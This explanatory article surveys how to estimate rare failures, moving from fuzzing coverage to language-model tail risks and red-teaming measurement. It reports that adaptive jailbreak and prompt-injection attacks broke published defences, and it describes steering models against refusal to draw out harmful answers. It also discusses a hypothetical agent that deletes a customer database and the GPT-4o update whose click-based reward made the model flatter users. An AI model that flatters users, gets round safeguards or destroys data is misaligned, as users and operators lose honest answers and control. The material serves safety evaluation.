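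Many real fuzzing campaigns eventually find almost nothing new. Liyanage and colleagues found that in 72% of 138 OSS-Fuzz projects, the fuzzers had reached no additional functions in five months. In most projects, about 30% or more of the functions that a static analysis tool considered reachable had never been executed, which Liyanage and colleagues think is unrealistically high. The tool also misses some reachable functions, since in most projects the fuzzers had run more functions than it considered reachable. So neither the lack of new coverage nor the static analysis shows how much is left to find.

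### Estimating how much code is left

Other estimators try to count the code a fuzzer could eventually reach, known as its reachable coverage. The simplest, the first-order jackknife, comes from capture-recapture surveys of animals. It adds the number of singletons to the number of code elements already seen. The Chao2 estimator instead adds

$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

where $f_2$ is the number of elements that exactly two inputs have run. The statistician Anne Chao designed it as a lower bound, because any number of species can hide in the remaining probability if they are rare enough. A coverage rate of 2 in a million could come from 20 branches with a probability of one in 10 million each, or from 20,000 branches with a probability of one in 10 billion each.

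Liyanage and colleagues first looked for programs on which fuzzing had reached its limit. They examined week-long campaigns by 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. Coverage had clearly levelled off for only one program when plotted on a logarithmic time axis.

They then tested seven estimators on six real programs, with 30 week-long campaigns each. The table gives average numbers of basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch).

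| Program | Blocks run after one day | Reachable blocks, as estimated after one day | Blocks run after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362 to 17,237 | 22,555 |
| FreeType | 6,294 | 6,439 to 7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| JasPer | 3,959 | 4,004 to 4,517 | 4,584 |
| JsonCpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782 to 3,105 | 3,056 |

In five of the six programs, the fuzzer ran more blocks within a week than any of the seven estimators had predicted it could ever reach. After a day on gif2png and JsonCpp, all seven estimates of the number of blocks left to find were zero. For JsonCpp, they were already zero after three hours, at 1,095 blocks. The estimates could match and still all be wrong because every estimator relies on counts of rare species, and there were none left to count.

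The estimators did better on five very small programs (63 to 228 blocks), where fuzzing could run every reachable block. Their estimates were too low at first, then became too high one or two orders of magnitude before the fuzzer had reached everything. After that, most came within 15% of the true value, and the error shrank as testing continued.

Adaptive bias can't fully explain the low estimates. Liyanage and colleagues also simulated campaigns by sampling from the six real programs' recorded data, which gave them a fixed distribution and a known limit. The estimates were still too low early on, and they contained almost no information about the limit until a campaign had run about a tenth of the tests needed to reach it.

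Researchers have not yet tested these estimators on large programs whose reachable code is known. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose to generate 100 such programs, averaging 100,000 lines of code, and try 12 estimators on them. They also plan to vary how they group a campaign's data into time slices, since a reliable estimate should not depend much on that choice. They cite a 2024 study of a related testing problem in which the estimates did depend on it.

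In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues plan to test a recently proposed stopping point, when the number of elements run by exactly one input (singletons) equals the number run by exactly two (doubletons). The hypothesis is that coverage feedback has little effect by then and the estimates become reliable. They will compare fuzzing with and without feedback, and will also use generated programs for which the correct estimate is known.

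Both papers are registered reports, which publish a study's design before its results, so neither adds evidence yet. The case for the stopping point rests partly on a theorem that, if all elements are equally likely, the undiscovered elements never outnumber the singletons after that point. But a thousand extra branches, each with a probability of one in a trillion, would add only about 0.01 to the expected number of singletons after 10 million runs. Attanayake and colleagues accept that exceptions exist and want to know whether they matter in practice.

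### When Good-Turing runs high

With feedback off, Good-Turing tends to overestimate the discovery probability, because it counts branches and many branches run only when others do. Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program in which the 100th input is the first to enter a long section of code. That one input raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021 and the estimate from 0.04 to 10.2, which is too large to be a probability.

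Their remedy is to count the inputs that ran at least one singleton and divide that number by $n$. In the worked example, the estimate would drop from 2 in a million to 1 in 10 million if all 20 singletons came from a single input, and would stay the same if they came from 20 different inputs.

Lee and Böhme compared the two methods on eight real programs, with feedback switched off and 20 repetitions each. They checked each estimate by running the same number of inputs again and counting how many reached new code. In one 24-hour campaign on FreeType, a font library, 59 inputs produced 425 singletons. In the next batch of the same size, 58 inputs reached new code, so Good-Turing's estimate was about seven times too high and the new method's was almost exactly right. On the image library libpng, where six different inputs produced one singleton each, both methods predicted six discoveries,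 but there were three.

These errors change how long people run the fuzzer. On SQLite, the discovery probability fell below one in 1,000 after about six minutes. The new estimate fell below that level after seven minutes, and the Good-Turing estimate after almost six hours.

Lee and Böhme tested both methods on four programs in which fuzzing finds bugs within a day, and both greatly overestimated the chance of finding a bug. Good-Turing's average error was between 124 and 3,557 times the actual chance, and the new method's was between 38 and 348 times. This doesn't refute the claim that the discovery probability is an upper bound on the residual risk, since an upper bound can be loose. It does mean that most of the estimated discovery probability comes from new code that contains no bug the fuzzer would detect.

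These high estimates are compatible with the low ones from the other studies. The Good-Turing method estimates how often something new will turn up, which depends mainly on branches the fuzzer is close to finding. Reachable-coverage estimators also have to count the branches the fuzzer is least likely to find, and the data contain almost no information about those. Feedback makes both quantities harder to estimate, because most of the data come from before the fuzzer found its best seeds.

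### What the estimate is good for

Good-Turing estimates how many new branches this particular fuzzer will find if it keeps running. With 20 singletons in 10 million runs, at 1,000 runs a second and with feedback off, an engineer can expect about seven new branches in the next hour. With feedback on, the fuzzer may find many times more. The estimate helps engineers decide how to spend computer time. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of a tester who stops when a fuzzer finds fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes.

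They also developed a way to forecast when that will happen. They take stretches of the campaign, shuffle the data within each one so that it resembles sampling from a fixed distribution, and estimate the coverage rate. On logarithmic axes, the estimates lie roughly on a straight line, which they extend into the future. They tested the method on five programs, with 30 week-long campaigns for each. On four of the programs, its forecast error was at most a tenth of an existing method's. It did particularly well on long forecasts, up to three times the length of the campaign so far.

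The forecast holds only for the same tool, harness and seeds. Lee and Böhme suggest that when the estimated risk is low, a tester might start a new campaign with different seeds or settings, or switch to another testing technique. A new harness can make it possible to run code that the old campaign could never reach, and the number of singletons may then rise again.

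## Estimating rare failures of language models

A program that crashes on an input will usually crash on it again. A language model may answer the same prompt safely a thousand times and dangerously the next, because it normally picks its words at random. So the indicator in the definition of $p$, which was either 0 or 1, becomes a probability $r(x)$ that the model's answer to prompt $x$ is a failure:

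$$p = \sum_x r(x)\, f(x)$$

A failure probability of one in a million can arise in different ways. One prompt in a million might make the model fail every time, or every prompt might make it fail one time in a million. A tester who runs a single prompt ten million times will almost certainly see a failure in the second case but will probably see none in the first. Researchers mostly study the two cases separately. Some switch off the model's randomness and look for rare inputs, while others fix the input and look for rare outputs.

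### Rare inputs that put a chosen token first

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a score called a logit. In 2025, Wu and Hilton set the simple task of estimating how often a random input makes a model produce one particular token. The model always picks the token with the highest logit, and picking the chosen token counts as a "failure". This token is usually harmless, but it stands in for a harmful output because researchers can check its probability by brute force.

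Wu and Hilton computed reference probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions through small models with one, two or four layers. The task uses tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. At the bottom of that range, a token is the model's top-ranked output only about four times in the reference run, so the reference probability itself has a relative error of 48%.

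Wu and Hilton tried two importance samplers that choose whole token sequences. One uses the model's gradients to estimate which tokens would raise the target's logit, and the other runs a Markov chain through the possible sequences. Text is hard to search this way because tokens are discrete. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it gives only a rough indication of what swapping one token for another will do. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the tests in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that for the rarest tokens, both samplers often draw no sequence that gives the target the highest logit. Every recorded value is then zero, so the estimate is zero too. These are missed regions because the samplers could have reached those sequences.

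### Recombining activations

Wu and Hilton's other method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), avoids searching text. It works on the model's final activation, the list of 512 numbers from which these models compute their logits:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activations.
2. Whiten them, meaning shift, rotate and rescale them so that no two coordinates correlate and all vary equally.
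3. Split each activation into a part $a$, along a direction that favours the target token, and the remainder $b$.
4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and take the share of combinations that put the target first.

With 65,536 recorded activations, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of inputs in the brute-force run. The extra combinations are useful only if $a$ and $b$ are independent, but whitening just makes them uncorrelated.

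Suppose the target comes first only when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme for one input in 10,000. The true probability is $10^{-4}$ if they are always extreme together and zero if they never are, but QLD gives $10^{-8}$ in both cases. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, QLD mostly overestimated the probability, most strongly for the rarest tokens, but the method doesn't guarantee that it won't underestimate.

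### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), is essentially subset simulation applied to activations. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so failure begins at zero. Each round keeps the highest-scoring 40% of 2,000 activations, so estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 rounds.

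GA-AMLS changes activations at random, and it needs the probability of each new activation to stay consistent with the operating distribution. Parulekar and Liu calculate this probability by fitting a Student-t distribution to each whitened coordinate, which makes extreme values more likely than a normal distribution would. GA-AMLS therefore estimates how often the target would rank first if activations followed the fitted distributions. Real inputs may produce extreme activations more often, or may never produce some of the activations that the sampler visits.

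A bad fit can make estimates far too low. In Parulekar and Liu's test on 12 tokens from the hardest input distribution, a normal curve produced 11 estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. Their standard Student-t formula produced one such estimate, and a version that allowed still more extreme values produced none.

The sampling diagnostics did not reveal the error. The chains accepted new activations at close to the intended rate of 57%, even in runs whose final estimates were more than 1,000 times too low, and they lost their dependence on their starting points within about 13 of the 900 steps per round. Repeating the runs did not reveal the error either. Parulekar and Liu ran 264 cases five times each, and the five estimates typically agreed to within about 25%, although errors varied between tokens by factors of hundreds or thousands in the worst settings. An engineer who relied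 on that agreement would have trusted estimates that were badly wrong.

### Scoring an estimate of zero

Wu and Hilton compared these methods using the Itakura–Saito loss, which becomes infinite when an estimate is exactly zero. They avoided this by fitting a curve that adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, but fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

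Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

$$\int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt$$

The integral adds up a penalty over the values between the true probability and the estimate. The denominator makes the penalty larger for values closer to zero, and $\alpha$ controls how much larger. Multiplying the integral by $p^{\alpha-2}$ makes the penalty for a given relative error about the same for common and rare events.

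Ignoring the small constant $\varepsilon$, the loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ is 3.0 whether an estimate is ten times too low or ten times too high. At $\alpha = 2$, which gives the Itakura–Saito loss, it is 6.7 for the low estimate and 1.4 for the high one. For errors of a factor of 1,000, these become 992 and 5.9.

The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero, and it also sets the size of the penalty. The loss treats an estimate of zero roughly as if it were $\varepsilon$. In the $\alpha = 1.5$ comparison, $\varepsilon$ was $3.5\times10^{-12}$, so for a token with probability $10^{-8}$, an estimate of zero was penalized roughly like one that was about 2,900 times too low.

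The table gives the average losses for the models with one, two and four layers. Lower is better.

| Method | Equal penalties ($\alpha = 1.5$) | Underestimates cost more ($\alpha = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search over tokens | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Markov chain over tokens | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

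When overestimates and underestimates carry equal penalties, GA-AMLS performs best, though only narrowly on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD performs best on all three models because it usually overestimates. The GA-AMLS result is less robust, since GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model once Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the least reliable reference values.

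They describe QLD's upward bias as a conservative hedge, which might suit an audit for catastrophic risks. QLD is also at least 300 times faster. But its average loss of 2,017 on the two-layer model should worry anyone who plans to rely on it. At $\alpha = 2$, an estimate a million times too high gives a loss of only about 13, so overestimates can't explain that average. QLD must have severely underestimated the probabilities of at least a few tokens.

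### RARETRAP

Outsiders can't use methods that read activations on a model they can reach only through its public interface, and the single-token task is very different from anything a user would call a failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) addresses both problems. Its method, RARETRAP, looks for prompts that make a model write at least 20,000 tokens or repeat itself almost endlessly, either of which can be expensive for whoever runs the model.

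Subset simulation needs inputs that it can change by small amounts, so RARETRAP builds its prompts from numbers:

1. Draw 200 independent standard normal numbers.
2. Use a fixed random map to turn them into 40 points in the embedding space of a second, usually small model, called the surrogate. (An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model.)
3. Replace each point with the nearest token and join the 40 tokens into a prompt.
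4. Send the prompt to the model under test and measure the length or repetitiveness of its answer.

The method then runs subset simulation on the 200 numbers, with 1,000 prompts per level. The method defines $g$ as the failure threshold minus the measured severity.

RARETRAP can estimate a probability with as few as 200 evaluations, as Eshra and colleagues report, but only in runs that stop before subset simulation. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts cause a failure, the program stops and reports the plain Monte Carlo estimate. This happened in 16 of 40 tests on openly available models. The other 24 took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

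Some of those didn't need subset simulation either. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, one run of 1,900 evaluations estimated the probability of an overlong answer at 1.8%. Plain sampling with as many prompts would find about 35 failures, for a relative error of 17%. Subset simulation's own formula gives a relative error of 16% if the chains are moderately correlated ($\gamma = 3$ again). The method helps much more at lower probabilities. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, it estimated a probability of 0.000335 after 3,700 evaluations. Plain sampling with that many prompts would find about one failure on average.

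### Could the chains have been trapped?

A chain can lose a failure region if severity rises faster somewhere else, as on Breitung's two-load frame. Answer length seems a risky measure of severity for this reason. In a typical run on one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, the cut-off rose from 637 tokens to 1,267 and then to 20,000. Eshra and colleagues observe that an answer that fails to stop tends to run to whatever limit they set. So some prompts may get endless answers while all their neighbours get short, ordinary ones. A run would find such a prompt, the equivalent of the panel's silent clips, only if it happened to be among the first 1,000.

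The main evidence that RARETRAP doesn't miss large failure regions is a comparison with plain Monte Carlo. Eshra and colleagues ran RARETRAP five times in each of four configurations, two for each kind of failure. The average of the five estimates fell inside the 95% Monte Carlo interval in all four configurations, as did most of the single runs. This is good evidence that RARETRAP missed no large region in those cases, but it can't be extended to much rarer failures, where a missed region would do the most harm. Eshra and colleagues limit their accuracy claims to the range they checked.

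In a run on Qwen3-14B with 100 starting numbers instead of 200, the cut-off stayed at 275 tokens for two consecutive levels. The run took six levels and 5,500 evaluations, and the results include no probability for it. Ties may be the cause, since many different draws can lead to the same prompt or to answers of the same length, and RARETRAP does not correct for this. Other changes to the settings moved the estimates for this model up or down, in one case by a factor of about 30. Each change also alters the distribution of prompts, so a difference between estimates could be real or could come from a stuck run.

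### A probability over made-up prompts

Even a perfect RARETRAP estimate is a probability under a prompt distribution that doesn't match any user's. The prompts are short strings of characters from mixed scripts, with no clear request. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning exceeded 20,000 tokens on all 200 of its first prompts, but this doesn't mean it does so for every user.

The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. For one Nemotron model, the estimated probability of an overlong answer was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.93% when the small model Qwen3-0.6B did. Neither figure is more correct, because they apply to different prompts. Eshra and colleagues call their results controlled reference measures and warn against reading them as rates in deployment. The results are useful for comparing models on the same strange inputs. A model that loops forever on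 some ordinary English request would easily pass this test, because such requests almost never appear among its inputs.

### Rare answers to one prompt

When the prompt is fixed, the only randomness is in how the model samples its answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

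Generating ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, with an unsafe version of the same model as the proposal. They use activation steering to make the model more likely to comply. They take the difference between its average activations on safe and unsafe examples and add it to the activations as the model generates each answer. An automatic judge identifies the harmful answers, and each one gets the usual weight. The two probabilities in that weight are products over all the answer's tokens, so small differences at each token can multiply into a huge weight.

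Angell and colleagues limit this in two ways. They can mix the steered model's probabilities with the original's at each token, and they can switch to the original model after some number of tokens. They use a version of the cross-entropy method to choose the steering strength, mixing share and switching point on a tenth of the requests, and apply the same settings to every request. Their estimates from 1,000 answers mostly agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000.

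### Harmful answers that a steered model avoids

Mixing ensures that no region is excluded, because the proposal can produce anything the original model can, but a run of samples can still miss a region. Suppose each of the first ten tokens is drawn from the steered model or the original with equal probability, and the original writes the rest. In the worst case, the steered model never chooses any of an answer's first ten tokens, and the proposal produces that answer $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times less often than the original does. If the original produces it once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 10,000 runs of 1,000 samples will contain it. If mixing continued over a full page of text, the worst-case chance would be negligible.

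For the harmful requests, Angell and colleagues steer the model against refusal. This suppresses the opening words of answers that begin by refusing and then explain the forbidden thing anyway, "for educational purposes". If a model usually fails this way, the steered proposal will mostly produce a different kind of harmful answer, and the estimate will mostly measure that kind.

The published comparison can't show how often a tiny estimate is badly wrong, because Angell and colleagues left out every request for which 10,000 ordinary answers included no harmful one. That excluded 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at $5\times10^{-12}$. For a paraphrase of the same request, the estimate was 0.0015, or 300 million times higher. Models are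 sensitive to wording, and Angell and colleagues confirmed by ordinary sampling that the paraphrases with the highest estimates do produce harmful answers sooner. Ordinary sampling can't confirm the low figure, because 10,000 clean answers would only put the probability below about 0.0003.

### Training the proposal

Steering needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, which may not exist if the behaviour is rare enough. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a proposal without such examples. They start with a copy of the model and adjust its parameters to increase a surrogate score, a smooth quantity that should rise as failure gets closer. A penalty for moving away from the original model stops the copy from collapsing onto a few outputs. The penalty gets stronger as the importance weights become more unequal. After training, they freeze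 the copy, draw fresh answers from it and weight them as usual.

Testing the method required rare events with known probabilities. Each event was the appearance of a certain token somewhere in the output. At each step of an ordinary run, the model assigns that token a probability, even if it chooses a different one. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. About a million ordinary runs of the small model GPT-2 were enough to estimate a probability of 4 in a billion to within 1%.

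On 60 such events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, estimates from 128 answers sampled from the trained proposal fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability 95% of the time, averaged over the events. For events with probabilities from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$, the whole procedure, including training, used less than 1/800 of the compute that plain Monte Carlo needed at every accuracy level tested.

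Yang and colleagues also tested a Markov chain method by Dorman and colleagues on the same events. It did well on the most common event, which had a probability of 6 in 10,000. On three events with probabilities from about 2 in a million down to 1 in 70 million, it never encountered the token and returned an estimate of zero. The usual convergence check compares the chains with one another, so chains that have all missed the same region can pass it.

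### What the surrogate leaves out

The trained proposal did so well partly because the tests used an ideal surrogate to guide it. This surrogate was the log probability of the token that defined the event, so it covered every way the event could happen. Real failures rarely have such a surrogate. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent, a model that acts on a computer by itself, that deletes important data. A surrogate for this failure might reward the delete command.

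Say an agent destroys a customer database in 10 of every million runs, once with the delete command and nine times by overwriting the records with blanks. Training on the delete surrogate produces a proposal that deletes in half its runs and overwrites about as often as before. In 500 runs, it will make about 250 deletions, each with a weight of 0.000002, and has a 0.45% chance of making any overwrites. Without an overwrite, the estimate will be about one in a million with a relative error of 4.5%, although the true probability is ten times higher. The failing runs will all have equal weights, so checking the weights won't reveal the problem.

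Yang and colleagues acknowledge that observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths", and that the penalty can't recover failures that the surrogate misses. A surrogate that is too broad does less damage than one that is too narrow, since it mostly wastes samples on harmless runs. For the database, a score that rewards any command that changes the records would be better than one that rewards only deletion.

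Their tests also hint that an event can be harder to estimate when it can occur in more ways. One test required three words ("the", "was" and "connect") to appear in a fixed order, while another allowed them in any order. The any-order event was three times as probable, but the trained proposal needed 4,096 samples to reach the same accuracy, compared with 1,152 for the fixed-order event.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

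None of these estimates covers prompts that the tester never tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) addresses this problem with extreme value theory, which describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the sample's size. Engineers use the theory to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a few decades of river levels. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability $r(x)$ of a bad answer to each prompt $x$ in a sample, then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts to forecast the highest $r(x)$ in a much larger sample.

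Estimating each $r(x)$ by sampling took a lot of compute, so they sometimes used the probability of one specific harmful text instead. This stand-in can only underestimate $r(x)$, because a model can phrase the same harm in many ways. Angell and colleagues replaced it with their own estimates and tested the forecast on 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests. From a random 30% of the paraphrases, they predicted the worst risks among the other 70% well. But with about 25 paraphrases of each request, nearly every request will have had some in both parts, so the test did not show how well the forecast works when a kind of request is missing from the evaluation.

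Suppose that of 1,000 test prompts drawn from real traffic, about 100 have a risk above $10^{-8}$ of producing a harmful answer, ten have a risk above $10^{-7}$ and one has a risk above $10^{-6}$. The share of prompts with a risk above $t$ is then about $10^{-9}/t$. If this pattern continues, with no separate failure region, the riskiest of a million prompts has a risk of around 0.001, and all million together should produce about 0.02 harmful answers.

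Suppose one prompt in 100,000 mixes two alphabets, and the model answers half of those harmfully. A million prompts include about ten of them, which produce about five harmful answers, more than 200 times the forecast. The 1,000 test prompts had only a 1% chance of including one. In the other 99% of evaluations, the data, the fitted line and its error bars are the same as if the fault didn't exist.

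Extreme value theory still holds here. It describes what happens as the sample grows without limit, and a large enough sample would contain mixed-alphabet prompts and show a second bend in the pattern. The forecast relies on 1,000 prompts already reaching far enough into the tail, and we can't confirm from those prompts that they do.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation replays recent conversations with a new model. This is plain Monte Carlo sampling from something close to the operating distribution, with no proposal distribution or extrapolation, so the rule of three roughly applies as long as the replayed conversations resemble real use.

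A replay of 700,000 conversations would probably have come across the mixed-alphabet fault. It would include about seven mixed-alphabet prompts, with a 97% chance that at least one would get a harmful answer. But the audit would probably not flag the fault, because the expected three or four harmful answers fall short of its threshold of ten. If the fault were ten times rarer, the replay would most likely contain no failures from it.

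Evaluators could combine replay with importance sampling by taking contexts from real conversations and using a steered or trained proposal to estimate the probability of a bad answer in each, even when that probability is far too small to detect from one replayed answer. Angell and colleagues suggest something close to this as future work, with prompts drawn from a model of ordinary users. The combination would help most with failures that have a small probability in every context. If a failure is confined to one kind of prompt, evaluators would still have to replay prompts of that kind to find it.

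## Red-teaming results that report few or no failures

Replayed traffic contains few conversations in which someone is trying hard to make the model misbehave, so developers also use red teams. Red teams traditionally described the faults they found. Increasingly, they also report a failure rate, and readers tend to take a low rate as evidence that the model is safe.

### The attack success rate

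A typical red-teaming pipeline has four parts:

1. A list of harms sets out what the model should not do, such as helping someone make a poison.
2. A generator writes test conversations aimed at those harms. It may be a group of people, a fixed file of prompts or another language model.
3. The target model answers.
4. A judge, often another language model, decides whether each answer is a failure.

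The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge marks as successful. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the generator writes conversation $x$, let $r(x)$ again be the probability that the target's answer is a failure, and let $d(x)$ be the probability that the judge notices such a failure. If the judge raises no false alarms, the attack success rate is on average

$$A = \sum_x d(x)\, r(x)\, q(x)$$

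The formula for the failure probability $p$ uses the operating distribution $f(x)$ instead of $q(x)$ and omits $d(x)$. $A$ is therefore a rate under the generator's distribution. Like the success rate of any other search, it is neither the frequency of failures in use nor an upper bound on that frequency.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many red-teaming studies report a success rate without defining what it estimates. They think each study should specify what counts as a success, which distribution of harmful goals it covers, what resources the attacker has, and how many tries the attacker gets at each goal. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, they varied how randomly the target model picks its words. The average success rate of a single try hardly changed except at the most random settings, but the success probabilities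 of individual prompts changed a lot.

How successes are spread across prompts matters when an attacker can try again. Suppose 10 prompts out of 100 always succeed and the rest never do. The success rate is 10% with one try per prompt, and still 10% with 50. If instead all 100 prompts succeed one time in ten, the rate is also 10% with one try per prompt, but 99.5% with 50.

### A generator that writes one kind of prompt

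Say a chat assistant has a million conversations a day. One in 1,000 is a role-play, and one in 1,000 mixes two alphabets. The assistant gives dangerous advice in 20% of the role-plays, 50% of the mixed-alphabet conversations, and no others.

The red team's generator writes almost only role-plays, and just one in a million of its prompts mixes alphabets. Its attacks initially succeed 20% of the time, so the developer retrains the assistant until role-plays no longer work, and then runs 100,000 new attacks. In 95% of such runs, none of the attacks succeeds.

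| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 20% | 0% |
| Real failures a day in role-plays | 200 | 0 |
| Real failures a day in mixed-alphabet conversations | 500 | 500 |

The attack success rate has dropped to zero, but the real failure rate has dropped by only 29%. Anyone who applied the rule of three to the clean run would expect at most 30 failures a day. The earlier attack success rate of 20% overstated the real failure rate, since 20% of a million conversations would be 200,000 failures a day, and there were 700.

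### Why rewarding success narrows the search

Nobody has to choose such a narrow generator. Training can produce one. In reinforcement learning, a generator writes prompts, receives a reward when one succeeds, and becomes more likely to write similar prompts. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from ordinary text. If $q_0$ is the generator's distribution before training, $R(x)$ the average reward for prompt $x$, and the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q_0$, then the distribution that scores best is

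$$q(x) \propto q_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common before training, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%. With $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal generator writes the first kind $e^{0.4/0.05}$, or about 3,000, times as often as the second. It almost never writes the second kind, even though half of those prompts succeed. Actual training can be worse than the formula predicts, because the generator learns only from prompts it has tried. If it finds one successful pattern early, it may never try the other. The cross-entropy method failed in the same way on the panel with silent clips.

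One remedy for this generator collapse is to train the generator to write each kind of prompt in proportion to its success rate, which in the example gives a split of 64% to 36%. This lowers the overall attack success rate from about 90% to 76%, so a team that rates its generators by that measure will prefer the one that explores less.

Another remedy is to reward the generator for novelty, as Hong and colleagues did in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024). They reported that ordinary reinforcement learning left generators with a small number of effective prompts, and that a bonus for prompts unlike earlier ones widened the range without making the attacks less effective. Their generator also drew toxic answers from a version of Llama 2 that had been heavily trained not to give them. This is decent evidence that plain reward-seeking misses failures that a broader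 search can find. However, we can't infer from it how many kinds of failure the broader search still misses, and a generator can get part of the novelty bonus by rewording an old attack.

### Robustness claims that fell to adaptive attackers

A fixed set of prompts can become outdated. If developers train a model on known attacks, or keep adjusting a defence until it blocks them, they should expect a low success rate for those attacks whether or not the model resists any others.

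An attacker can make tiny changes to a picture that cause an image classifier to mislabel it, and many published defences seemed to prevent this. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on making the classifier's gradients useless, so attacks that follow the gradient found nothing even though misclassified pictures still existed. They redesigned the attacks for each defence and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

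In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the field repeating the mistake with language models, in a worse form. They examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its rules, or prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. For most of them, the original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero. Those evaluations relied mostly on fixed attacks, or on general-purpose automated ones that used little compute.

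The new evaluation let the attacker adapt. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with whichever method seemed most likely to work (gradients, reinforcement learning or evolutionary search) and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand and excluded any that had only fooled the judge.

Against adaptive attacks, most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two defences that mark or repeat the trusted instructions had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but the adaptive search beat both in over 95% of cases. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of prompt injection, and reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks. The best of four filters for malicious text still let through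 71% of attacks, although the attacker could see the filter's verdicts and confidence scores.

These rates don't measure how often the defences fail in use either. Few users are determined attackers with a computing cluster, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not ask what resources it takes to break a defence. They also warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because the benchmarks differ. But the results do show that a near-zero rate on old attacks does not imply a near-zero rate on new ones.

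Adaptive search can also miss failures. MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, failed 76% of the time against a search that used no information about the defence and 95% of the time against one that used knowledge of how it worked. The weaker attack alone would have made MELON look about five times as robust, with 24% of attacks blocked instead of 5%. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison was uneven because it set several hundred people against one algorithm, but anyone who had run only the algorithm would have concluded that nearly a third of those scenarios were safe.

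Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust. At best, it can show that serious attempts to break the defence failed.

### The sycophancy that OpenAI did not test for

Adapting the attack does not help if nobody tests for the harm. The April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, passed several layers of review. OpenAI says it ran automated tests of skills and personality, had experts talk with the model, ran safety evaluations, and tried the model on a small share of users. It also used internal and external red teams for its most advanced models and for risky new products.

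None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users asking for something harmful. A user who gets too much praise for a bad plan has asked for nothing forbidden, so a red team working from a list of forbidden requests would probably have either left out that conversation or passed the model's answer.

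The trial on real users had a different weakness. Its measures included how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had also added those clicks to the model's training as a reward. OpenAI believes this weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. If people like being flattered, that preference pushes the model towards flattery in training and then raises its ratings in the trial. More users would have made the ratings more precise without removing this bias.

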